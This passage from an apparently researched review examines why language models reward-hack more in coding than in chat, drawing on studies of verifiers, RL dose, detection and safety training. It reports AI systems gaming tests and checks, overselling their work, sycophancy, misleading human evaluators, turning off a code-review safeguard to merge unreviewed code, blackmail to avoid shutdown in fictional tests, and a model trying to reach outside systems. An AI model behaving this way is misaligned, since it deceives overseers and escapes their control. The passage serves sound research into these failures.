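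The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked about 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Qwen, so the models had about the same ability to hack but different tendencies to do it. That difference could come from pretraining, but both models had also gone through other training before EleutherAI fine-tuned them, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

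Adding text to pretraining tests its effect more directly. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on invented documents. One set said that Claude always hacks when it can and the other that it never does, but neither contained examples of hacking. In the largest model, hacking on a range of everyday tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. Many of these hacks were mild, such as exaggerating a phone's features in a review.

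Rewriting the tests in Python problems remained very rare. Without the documents that described Claude as a hacker, a smaller model, Haiku, attempted it in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.09% with them. Later realistic training removed this increase, but small effects on milder behavior, such as political sycophancy, sometimes persisted.

This is some of the best evidence for the persona version of the pretrained-prior explanation, because descriptions of Claude's character changed its behavior without showing it what to do. But Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they put far more text about hacking at the end of pretraining than a model normally sees there.

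In a similar experiment, EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, some of which explained how to exploit its own coding problems. According to the model card *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), the model's success rate when asked to hack rose from 0.9% to 2.1%. Its hacks were mostly of the three kinds most common in the original model. The documents also described more elaborate hacks, such as reading the expected answer from a helper program, but the model didn't adopt them.

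Reinforcement learning then led to almost constant hacking within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed those three kinds of hack. Hacking didn't become common when few of the problems did, even though the starting model had the same habits, so those habits alone don't explain the outcome.

### Bugs, tampering and discovery

Two programs from Khalifa and colleagues show why the definition of a hack matters. In one task, a function had to find the largest proper divisor of a number, and the visible tests tried only 3 and 7. The model wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass. In another task, a function had to add up periods of time that might overlap. The model wrote a general solution that mishandles overlaps but passed because the visible tests contained none. The researchers count only the first as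 reward hacking.

Any model that makes programming mistakes will produce programs like the second one, so we should expect them from a base model. In the six tasks where Zhang's check didn't depend mainly on faulty tests or slow code, the untrained models gave the typical wrong output in 29% to 69% of all samples. Tampering is usually much rarer, and a model may need to know something about the verifier to do it.

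A hack can also begin as an accident and become deliberate. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of hacking and tested it on other kinds of hack throughout training. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful hacks had no words like "exploit" or "bypass" in the model's reasoning. Later, only 32 of 192 lacked such words. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might not produce the same change. If it does, a base model could produce hacks by accident, and training could add the inclination to cheat.

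How often the base model produces a hack matters more than whether it can produce it at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with AI judges supplying the reward. Some judges accepted empty tricks, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which trick would spread first from its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

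exposure = (responses per step) × (share of responses using the trick) × (share of those the judge accepts).

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge catches it more often.

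In 174,760 responses, the untrained model used any of 14 such tricks only 19 times. Even if a judge had accepted every one, they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step. When reinforcement learning started from this model, no trick spread within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on varying amounts of each trick before reinforcement learning. A trick then spread in 12 of the main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure spread first in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of them, and the trick that the model used most often spread first in only two.

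Lyu and colleagues showed that the starting model affects which hack appears by changing that model while keeping the judge and the training fixed. But the prediction covers only the first hack to spread. In several runs, another hack, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which models failed to exploit biases planted in a judge, and suggests that the rewarded behavior was too rare there for the models to find quickly.

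The starting hack rate is less useful for predicting when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded when hacks made up half of the responses across 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied widely for the same starting model, depending on the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the order of the problems. A better order of the same problems let the researchers train for about 97% longer before hacking took over.

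A base model's ability to produce a hack therefore doesn't show that pretraining explains it. The tricks in Lyu and colleagues' study were possible from the start but spread only after fine-tuning made them more common. To show that pretraining explains a hack, researchers would have to change the pretraining and see the hack rate change after the same reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues came closest to this test, and they found little lasting effect on tampering.

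None of these studies compared a model's hacks in coding and in chat before reinforcement learning, so they can't show that pretraining is why models misbehave more in coding.

### What sampling a base model can rule out

Sampling works well for finding common errors, but a small sample can miss even those. Zhang's audit drew 16 programs per task, and on some hard tasks only one to four of them passed the original tests. If four programs pass and all four are correct, the true error rate among passing programs could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 tasks where the audit had found none. Zhang attributes this to the small samples, which is plausible because the overall share of false positives didn't grow.

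Finding no hacks in n samples rules out only rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 samples without a hack, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a run with 512 responses per step, like R1-Zero's, would at first produce about one hack every six or seven steps. That is far below the rates at which tricks began to spread rapidly in Lyu and colleagues' runs. But those runs lasted only 300 steps, so they don't show whether such rare rewards would eventually make a hack common.

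Researchers can try to estimate how often rare hacks happen without waiting for them to occur. EleutherAI trained a copy of its model to hack, gave the original model the first few words of the copy's reasoning, and let it finish. They then adjusted the hack rate for how unlikely the original model was to write those words on its own. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated a rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The method missed most early hacks because they came from ordinary reasoning rather than reasoning about how to cheat. A very low estimate of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a model won't hack.

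Hacks that take many steps are the hardest to trace to the base model. Suppose an agent has to run the tests, open the test file, work out how the scoring works and then edit the file, and the base model takes each step 5% of the time when it has the opportunity. It would complete the hack about once in 160,000 attempts, so 10,000 samples would have a 6% chance of including it. If training made each step ten times as common, perhaps because the first three also help with honest debugging, the model would complete the hack about once in 16 attempts.

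In that case, the base model already produced every step of the hack, but training put them together. Researchers couldn't learn this from base model samples alone. They would also need to sample checkpoints during training and see whether the separate steps became common before the whole hack did.

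## Chat trained against weak judges, and mathematics trained against exact ones

Weak verifiers and heavy reinforcement learning usually occur together, but a few real models were trained with one and not the other. OpenAI has twice trained chat models on rewards that turned out to favor bad replies, and DeepSeek has trained models to write mathematical proofs that a program checks step by step. If weak verifiers cause misbehavior, the chat models should have misbehaved and the proof-writing models should not have. If heavy training is enough to cause it, the proof-writing models should have misbehaved.

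### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

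OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

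A change in the weights can be enough to reverse which reply scores higher. The scores in this example are invented.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

More training makes flattery rarer with the 80/20 weights but more common with the 40/60 weights, where the increase is slow at first. In the formula for KL-penalized training, an advantage of 0.02 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.22 at 1/β = 10 and by about 7.4 at 1/β = 100. A sycophantic model could therefore result from a slightly wrong reward and a lot of training, or from a badly wrong reward and a little training.

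We can't tell which happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published the number of steps, the number of prompts or the compute for the update. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says that the company blamed "overtraining" on short-term feedback, which sounds like too much training. But OpenAI's own statements describe too much emphasis on that feedback, not too many steps. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed.

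OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they had the same weakness as the reward. Before a release, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The model did well on that test, as would be expected of one trained to earn good ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

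The episode is good evidence that chat verifiers can be weak enough to cause large-scale misbehavior. It also makes it harder to treat chat as the case with a strong verifier, because OpenAI's earlier mixture of rewards apparently differed from the one in this episode by only a few adjustments.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The goblin episode, mentioned at the start as an error in a reward model, is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. By then, users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

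To find the cause, OpenAI compared model responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other responses might rise from 0.02% to 0.08%. Fine-tuning on model-written responses then spread the habit. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

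OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI doesn't say how much reinforcement learning it used here either. The rise in goblins during training fits the dose explanation, but training could amplify them only because the reward favored them. The rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is poor evidence about dose, because the fine-tuning data could have caused it without any further reward for goblins. A reply that mentions a goblin unnecessarily may still answer the question, so most of these replies were not hacks in the full sense, and the case is better evidence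 of how a small scoring error spreads than of how models come to cheat.

### People who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF

Neither episode included a comparison with a model trained on a better reward, but an older experiment did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice.

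The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters. One, based on Llama 2, read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained one version of this model with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, but in a pilot study people checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

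Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Rise in overall acceptance, in percentage points |
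|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet the evaluator could easily find its error.

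Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an accurate reward, given only for the correct choice or for passing all the official tests. This control is the most useful part of the study for separating the effect of a weak verifier from that of heavy reinforcement learning. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than with the weaker reward. Most of the increase under the weaker reward therefore came from rewarding roughly the same errors that the evaluators missed, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

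The amount of training also seems to have been small. The researchers list 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems for reinforcement learning, compared with 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT, although they do not give the number of steps. The study is therefore close to the missing combination of a weak verifier and light training, and its models did misbehave. Misbehavior was no rarer in question-answering than in programming. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs, though the models, evaluators and time limits differed between the two tasks.

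The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read, so the evaluators often had to trust the model's argument. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Raters with more time or help from AI tools might do much better, and these models are several generations old. But the later experiments on medical and science questions also found that models exploited a weak AI judge much more than a strong one.

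### A prover that exploited a fault in Lean

Formal proof checking is the nearest thing to an exact verifier. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a model gets no reward for a persuasive but invalid argument.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. A proof earned a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise. In each iteration of reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all. The paper does not give the number of iterations, so the total amount of reinforcement learning is unknown here too. Matching the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training would take about 650 iterations.

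The larger model solved 49 of 658 problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a university mathematics competition. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one did not, often with an unusual technique involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

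Lean users started to doubt the technique within a day. In the discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), they pointed out that the two sample proofs didn't prove anything. Both used the command "apply?", which searches for a known result that would complete a step. When it finds nothing, it fills the gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean should then warn the user that the proof is incomplete.

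Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains why Lean gave no warning. The step with cardinal numbers changed the type level of the proof, a technical property that Lean uses to avoid paradoxes. When a proof combined this change with "apply?", Lean 4.9.0 did not report the placeholder, record the theorem or pass the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently relied on Lean's messages to decide whether a proof was correct, so it counted these proofs as successes. The kernel was sound, but DeepSeek's verifier could accept a proof that the kernel had not checked.

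At first it was unclear how many of the results were false. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, who relayed suggestions that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense. But in June 2025, George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, ran all 49 of the larger model's proofs through a stricter checker, and every one passed. Two of the formal problem statements contained mistakes that made the problems too easy, which left 47.

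DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had exploited the bug, and said that the larger model's outputs did not show this behavior. But the larger model may have exploited the bug once. DeepSeek had released solutions to miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and one of them relied on the same bug. The revised release omits that solution, and the larger model's score in the relevant category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. One participant in Jiang's thread took this as a sign that the larger model had written the false proof.

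Participants also disagreed about how far training had taught the models to exploit the bug. Rute asked why a model that could complete any proof with "apply?" didn't use it everywhere. Someone suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for the trick to become dominant. Another possible reason is that "apply?" rarely worked without the change of type level, so most attempts earned no reward.

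The trick may have started in fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The smaller model's strong PutnamBench results came when it wrote proofs without reasoning first. DeepSeek trained that mode mainly by repeatedly collecting proofs that Lean had accepted and fine-tuning on them. A false proof that passed the check could become an example to imitate, much like the few hacked solutions in Countdown-Code. The trick depended on a fault in the verifier, so a better check would have stopped it in either stage.

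### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it was given. Somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. For example, a problem might be about numbers greater than 2, but the formal version also assumes by mistake that they are less than 1. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so whatever conclusion the problem asks for has a valid proof, and Lean will accept it.

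DeepSeek's prover exploited such mistakes. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), a participant describes a mistranslated miniF2F problem that the prover solved by deriving a contradiction. The revised paper gives a similar example from another benchmark.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found that errors of this kind were much more common than hidden gaps in proofs. None of the 438 DeepSeek proofs they audited contained a "sorry", though the false proof had probably been withdrawn by then, since DeepSeek originally reported 439 solved problems on miniF2F. But an automatic comparison flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in the test set because their formal statements did not seem to match the original problems. That method is rough, and many mistranslations make a problem harder or impossible instead of easier.

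It is debatable whether the prover misbehaved in these cases. It was given a formal statement and proved it, so the error was in the translation. Coding tests show the same difference between precision and coverage, but the problem is much milder here because a prover has no control over which statements contain mistakes.

The kernel has had faults as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. The "disproof" relied on a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report (skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The same month, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only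 by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and it did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs.

These bugs show that an exact verifier can become less exact as models improve. They don't show that training teaches models to attack Lean, because they surfaced when people used AI to write proofs or look for faults. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* predicts that agents trained to get past formal checks will exploit any weaknesses in them, and offers a wager on a related claim. In December 2025, Rute wrote elsewhere in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that such exploitation had so far been rare.

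### Mathematics scored on the final answer

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics checks only the final answer, which is a weaker check than Lean. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, and earns the full reward for an invalid method. Lean would reject a proof that relied on that step.

How often a flawed method reaches the right answer by luck depends partly on the form of the answer. A random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question, but only once in 1,000 when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Answer checking is therefore a fairly strong verifier for some problems and a poor one for others. Whether a lucky method counts as a hack also depends on the task. It does no harm if the user only wants the number, but the response has failed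 if the user wants a proof or a reusable method.

Ren and colleagues' results on 15 AIME problems illustrate the difference between the two standards. DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 by taking the most common answer from 16 attempts. The larger prover wrote valid Lean proofs for 6, even though it was given the correct answers and had up to 512 attempts at each. This doesn't show that V3 reasoned badly on any of the problems, because writing a proof in Lean is harder than explaining one in words, and the two models were trained differently.

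The control in the experiment on human evaluators is more direct evidence of what answer-only rewards leave out. When the question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the correct answer, it did so more often, but its explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. The model had no incentive to improve its arguments, but it also had none to make bad arguments more persuasive, which may be why people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did after ordinary RLHF.

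### How little a prover can do wrong

DeepSeek's provers produced few known false proofs, and those depended on faults in the verifier, as the evaluator-advantage explanation predicts. This is only weak evidence against the dose explanation, because a model that only writes Lean proofs has no user to flatter, no test files to edit and no repository in which to look up the answer. It could earn an undeserved reward only through a fault in the checker or the statement, and DeepSeek's models used both. They may have cheated rarely mainly because they had few opportunities.

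Scores on proof benchmarks also can't show whether long training made the provers more likely to look for shortcuts in other tasks, as the dose explanation predicts. R1-Zero, which hacked often in Thaman's tests, is a more informative case because it can attempt general tasks and had a large, published amount of reinforcement learning. Much of that training was on mathematics with known answers, but it also included programming problems scored by tests, so the hacking could have come from weak verifiers.

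## Other differences between coding and chat: detection, safety training and task difficulty

Coding and chat also differ in ways other than their verifiers, amount of reinforcement learning and pretraining. Misbehavior is easier to catch in code, developers have done much of their safety training in chat, and coding tasks may be harder for models. Each of these differences could make coding look worse even if the verifiers and the amount of training were the same.

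### Misbehavior that leaves a trace

A coding agent leaves a record of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the test results it received. An auditor can search that record for a forbidden command, restore the original tests or write new ones. Most chat replies come with no such record. To find out that a persuasive answer is wrong, an auditor has to know something the rater didn't. Otherwise, the auditor will miss the same errors as the rater, and models will seem to misbehave less in chat than they do.

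In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. The researchers looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission. They classed either behavior as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed instructions, which the researchers had refined by having a second model argue against the severe verdicts. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

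In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them as the user's decisions. In another, a project required someone to review new code before it went live. The agent turned off the requirement, merged its own code, then turned the requirement back on.

The judge bases these verdicts on the session record. If an agent says that the tests pass, the judge looks for the command that ran them, and if there isn't one, the claim can count as overselling. The judge's instructions are to be cautious about claims that the session neither supports nor contradicts, unless the agent was expected to check them. Many factual claims in ordinary chat are of this kind, so the same judge would probably find little overselling there, even if it were common.

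OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has the closest thing to a comparable measurement in chat. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and checked the new replies for deception. It ran a similar test on its own staff's coding sessions, with a simulator standing in for outside tools. In chat, GPT-5.5 was more deceptive than GPT-5.4 in some categories and less in others. In coding, it was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though 0.01% of its turns reached the second-highest severity level and none reached the highest. OpenAI doesn't report the chat results on the same severity scale, so the two sets of results can't show whether the model behaves worse in coding.

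OpenAI's figure of 0.01% doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's figures of nearly 2%, because OpenAI judged single turns and Transluce judged whole sessions. If each turn had an independent 0.01% chance of a severe case, about 1% of 100-turn sessions would include one. The two groups also defined severity differently and studied different users.

OpenAI's chat results illustrate how hard it is to detect misbehavior without a record. GPT-5.5 seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that some of these cases are false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations. A separate test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users had reported an error, so it leaves out conversations where nobody noticed one.

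One deceptive habit in ChatGPT was easier to find because it involved a tool. According to a passage from OpenAI that Jayjader quotes in an online discussion, a training bug rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This behavior made up most of the deception OpenAI identified after release. It may have been the most common kind, but a false claim to have searched is also much easier to check than a bad argument.

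If models hacked equally often in coding and chat, auditors would have to be ten times as good at catching hacks in code to observe rates of 10% in coding and 1% in chat. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human evaluators judging models trained with ordinary RLHF caught wrong programs only about 1.5 to 1.75 times as often as wrong answers to questions. The evaluators didn't have full records of what the models had done, so the gap could be larger in an audit with those records.

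Detection isn't always reliable in code either. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects.

With better detection, the pattern might even reverse for some kinds of misbehavior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that skip parts of a task and imply that they finished it. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, hard to check with a program, or unlike ordinary software engineering. AI reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. But the author uses models mainly for unusually difficult work, so it is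 hard to separate the effect of poor checks from that of difficulty.

A fairer comparison would audit coding and chat equally rigorously. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that re-running real conversations gave useful estimates of how often four GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. It also reports that simulating tools realistically is a central difficulty, which matters more for coding agents than for plain chat.

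### Safety training that took place mostly in chat

Safety training aims to make a model honest and harmless rather than more capable. If developers do most of it in chat, it may remove misbehavior there but not when the model works as an agent.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved as agents because their safety training didn't cover that kind of work. In fictional tests of the models as agents, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the environments for their harmlessness training had been conversations without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat, but not for agents. The paper suggests that where safety training doesn't reach, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, such as how an AI in a dramatic story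 might behave. If so, safety training and the pretrained prior would be parts of the same explanation.

They also considered whether the misbehavior came from flawed rewards in safety training or had spread from training meant to make the models more capable. They largely rejected both explanations, partly because behavior kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out a contribution from capabilities training, where weak coding verifiers would have their effect.

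In one experiment, researchers added tool descriptions to some of the safety conversations and made the background instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the agentic tests improved faster than with the plain conversations alone. This suggests that the narrow format of the original training was part of the problem.

It can't have been the whole problem, because another dataset made up entirely of chat worked well. In it, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, and the model gave careful answers that explained its reasons. Training on about 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misbehavior in the agentic tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on about 30 million tokens of situations much like the tests, in which the model simply behaved well, reduced it only to 15%. Safety training in chat can therefore carry over to agents, but how well it carries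 over depends on what the model learns from it.

Safety training alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose capabilities training leaves a model hacking in 10% of attempts in both coding and chat, with equally weak verifiers and the same number of training steps. If safety training then removes nine-tenths of the hacks in chat and none in coding, the released model will hack in 10% of coding attempts and 1% of chat responses. Someone who tested only the released model might blame the coding verifiers or the amount of reinforcement learning on code, although both were the same in chat.

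In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a model to hack in coding environments used for real training, partly by training it on documents about reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the work elsewhere, considers this step realistic because such documents could easily slip into pretraining data. After the model learned to hack, ordinary RLHF restored good behavior in tests that resembled chat but not in agentic ones, even though the model and its history of hacking were the same in both.

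A similar gap appears in models already in use. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, first asked seven models what they would do in workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. Five of the models then worked as agents on small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut in conversation, even when asked to imagine having human impulses, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding attempts.

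This shows that good answers in chat are poor evidence of how a model will act. The gap between what models say and what they do isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts at the same coding tasks. The result doesn't compare hacking in chat with hacking in code, because a model gains nothing by cheating on a hypothetical question.

Uneven safety training could explain why models still hack in coding, but not how they learned to. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. If uneven safety training is the main cause of the difference, coding and chat should have similar hack rates just before safety training and diverge during it. If the coding rate is already much higher beforehand, something else must explain at least that part of the difference.

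### Tasks that models cannot pass honestly

Models may also hack more in coding because they more often face tasks they can't do. In the earlier calculation for an impossible task, hacks took over because there were no correct answers to compete with them. Suppose a model never hacks when it can succeed honestly and hacks 20% of the time when it can't. If half of its coding tasks but only 5% of its chat requests are too hard for it, it will hack in 10% of coding attempts and 1% of chat responses.

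In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues changed tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

When researchers changed the expected result of a single test so that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short programming problems. This 26-fold difference can't be explained by impossibility, which was the same in both sets. The model had more files and tools in the software projects, and so probably more ways to cheat. The instructions and software also differed somewhat between the two sets.

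Some models cheated far less when they had an acceptable way to fail. On software projects with two contradictory tests, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Letting models resubmit their work after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Chat may also differ from coding in how it rewards honest failure. A test suite usually gives no reward for it, but a chat rater can give some credit when a model admits what it doesn't know, so the model would gain less by bluffing. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to that admission, chat has the same problem as coding.

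Ozer and Nti found that the rate of cheating can depend heavily on the instructions. Their original prompt told the models to follow the written specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of attempts and Qwen3.7-Plus in 69%. In later exploratory runs, Kimi K3 cheated in 69% of attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. When Ozer and Nti added a short passage saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts.

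Much of the original cheating was therefore a choice between conflicting instructions, so a rate from tasks like these shouldn't be read as a general tendency to cheat. But AI judges found that the models' reasoning mentioned the conflict in 97% of cheating attempts, while the final report explained it clearly in only 30%. Ozer and Nti also found that messages about repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in the main experiment. That comparison was exploratory, and the result of their planned test of pressure in general was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

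A cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how far a model may go when a task can't be done. AISI had misconfigured the test, which made it impossible. The model tried many times to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. This set off an alarm and did no damage.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain AISI's more general results. In its July 2026 report, AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. If only difficulty mattered, more capable models should cheat less on the same tasks, since they can solve more of them honestly. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in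 Cybersecurity Evaluations*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some attempts. More capable models may also notice more ways to cheat, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

### Experiments that vary the difficulty

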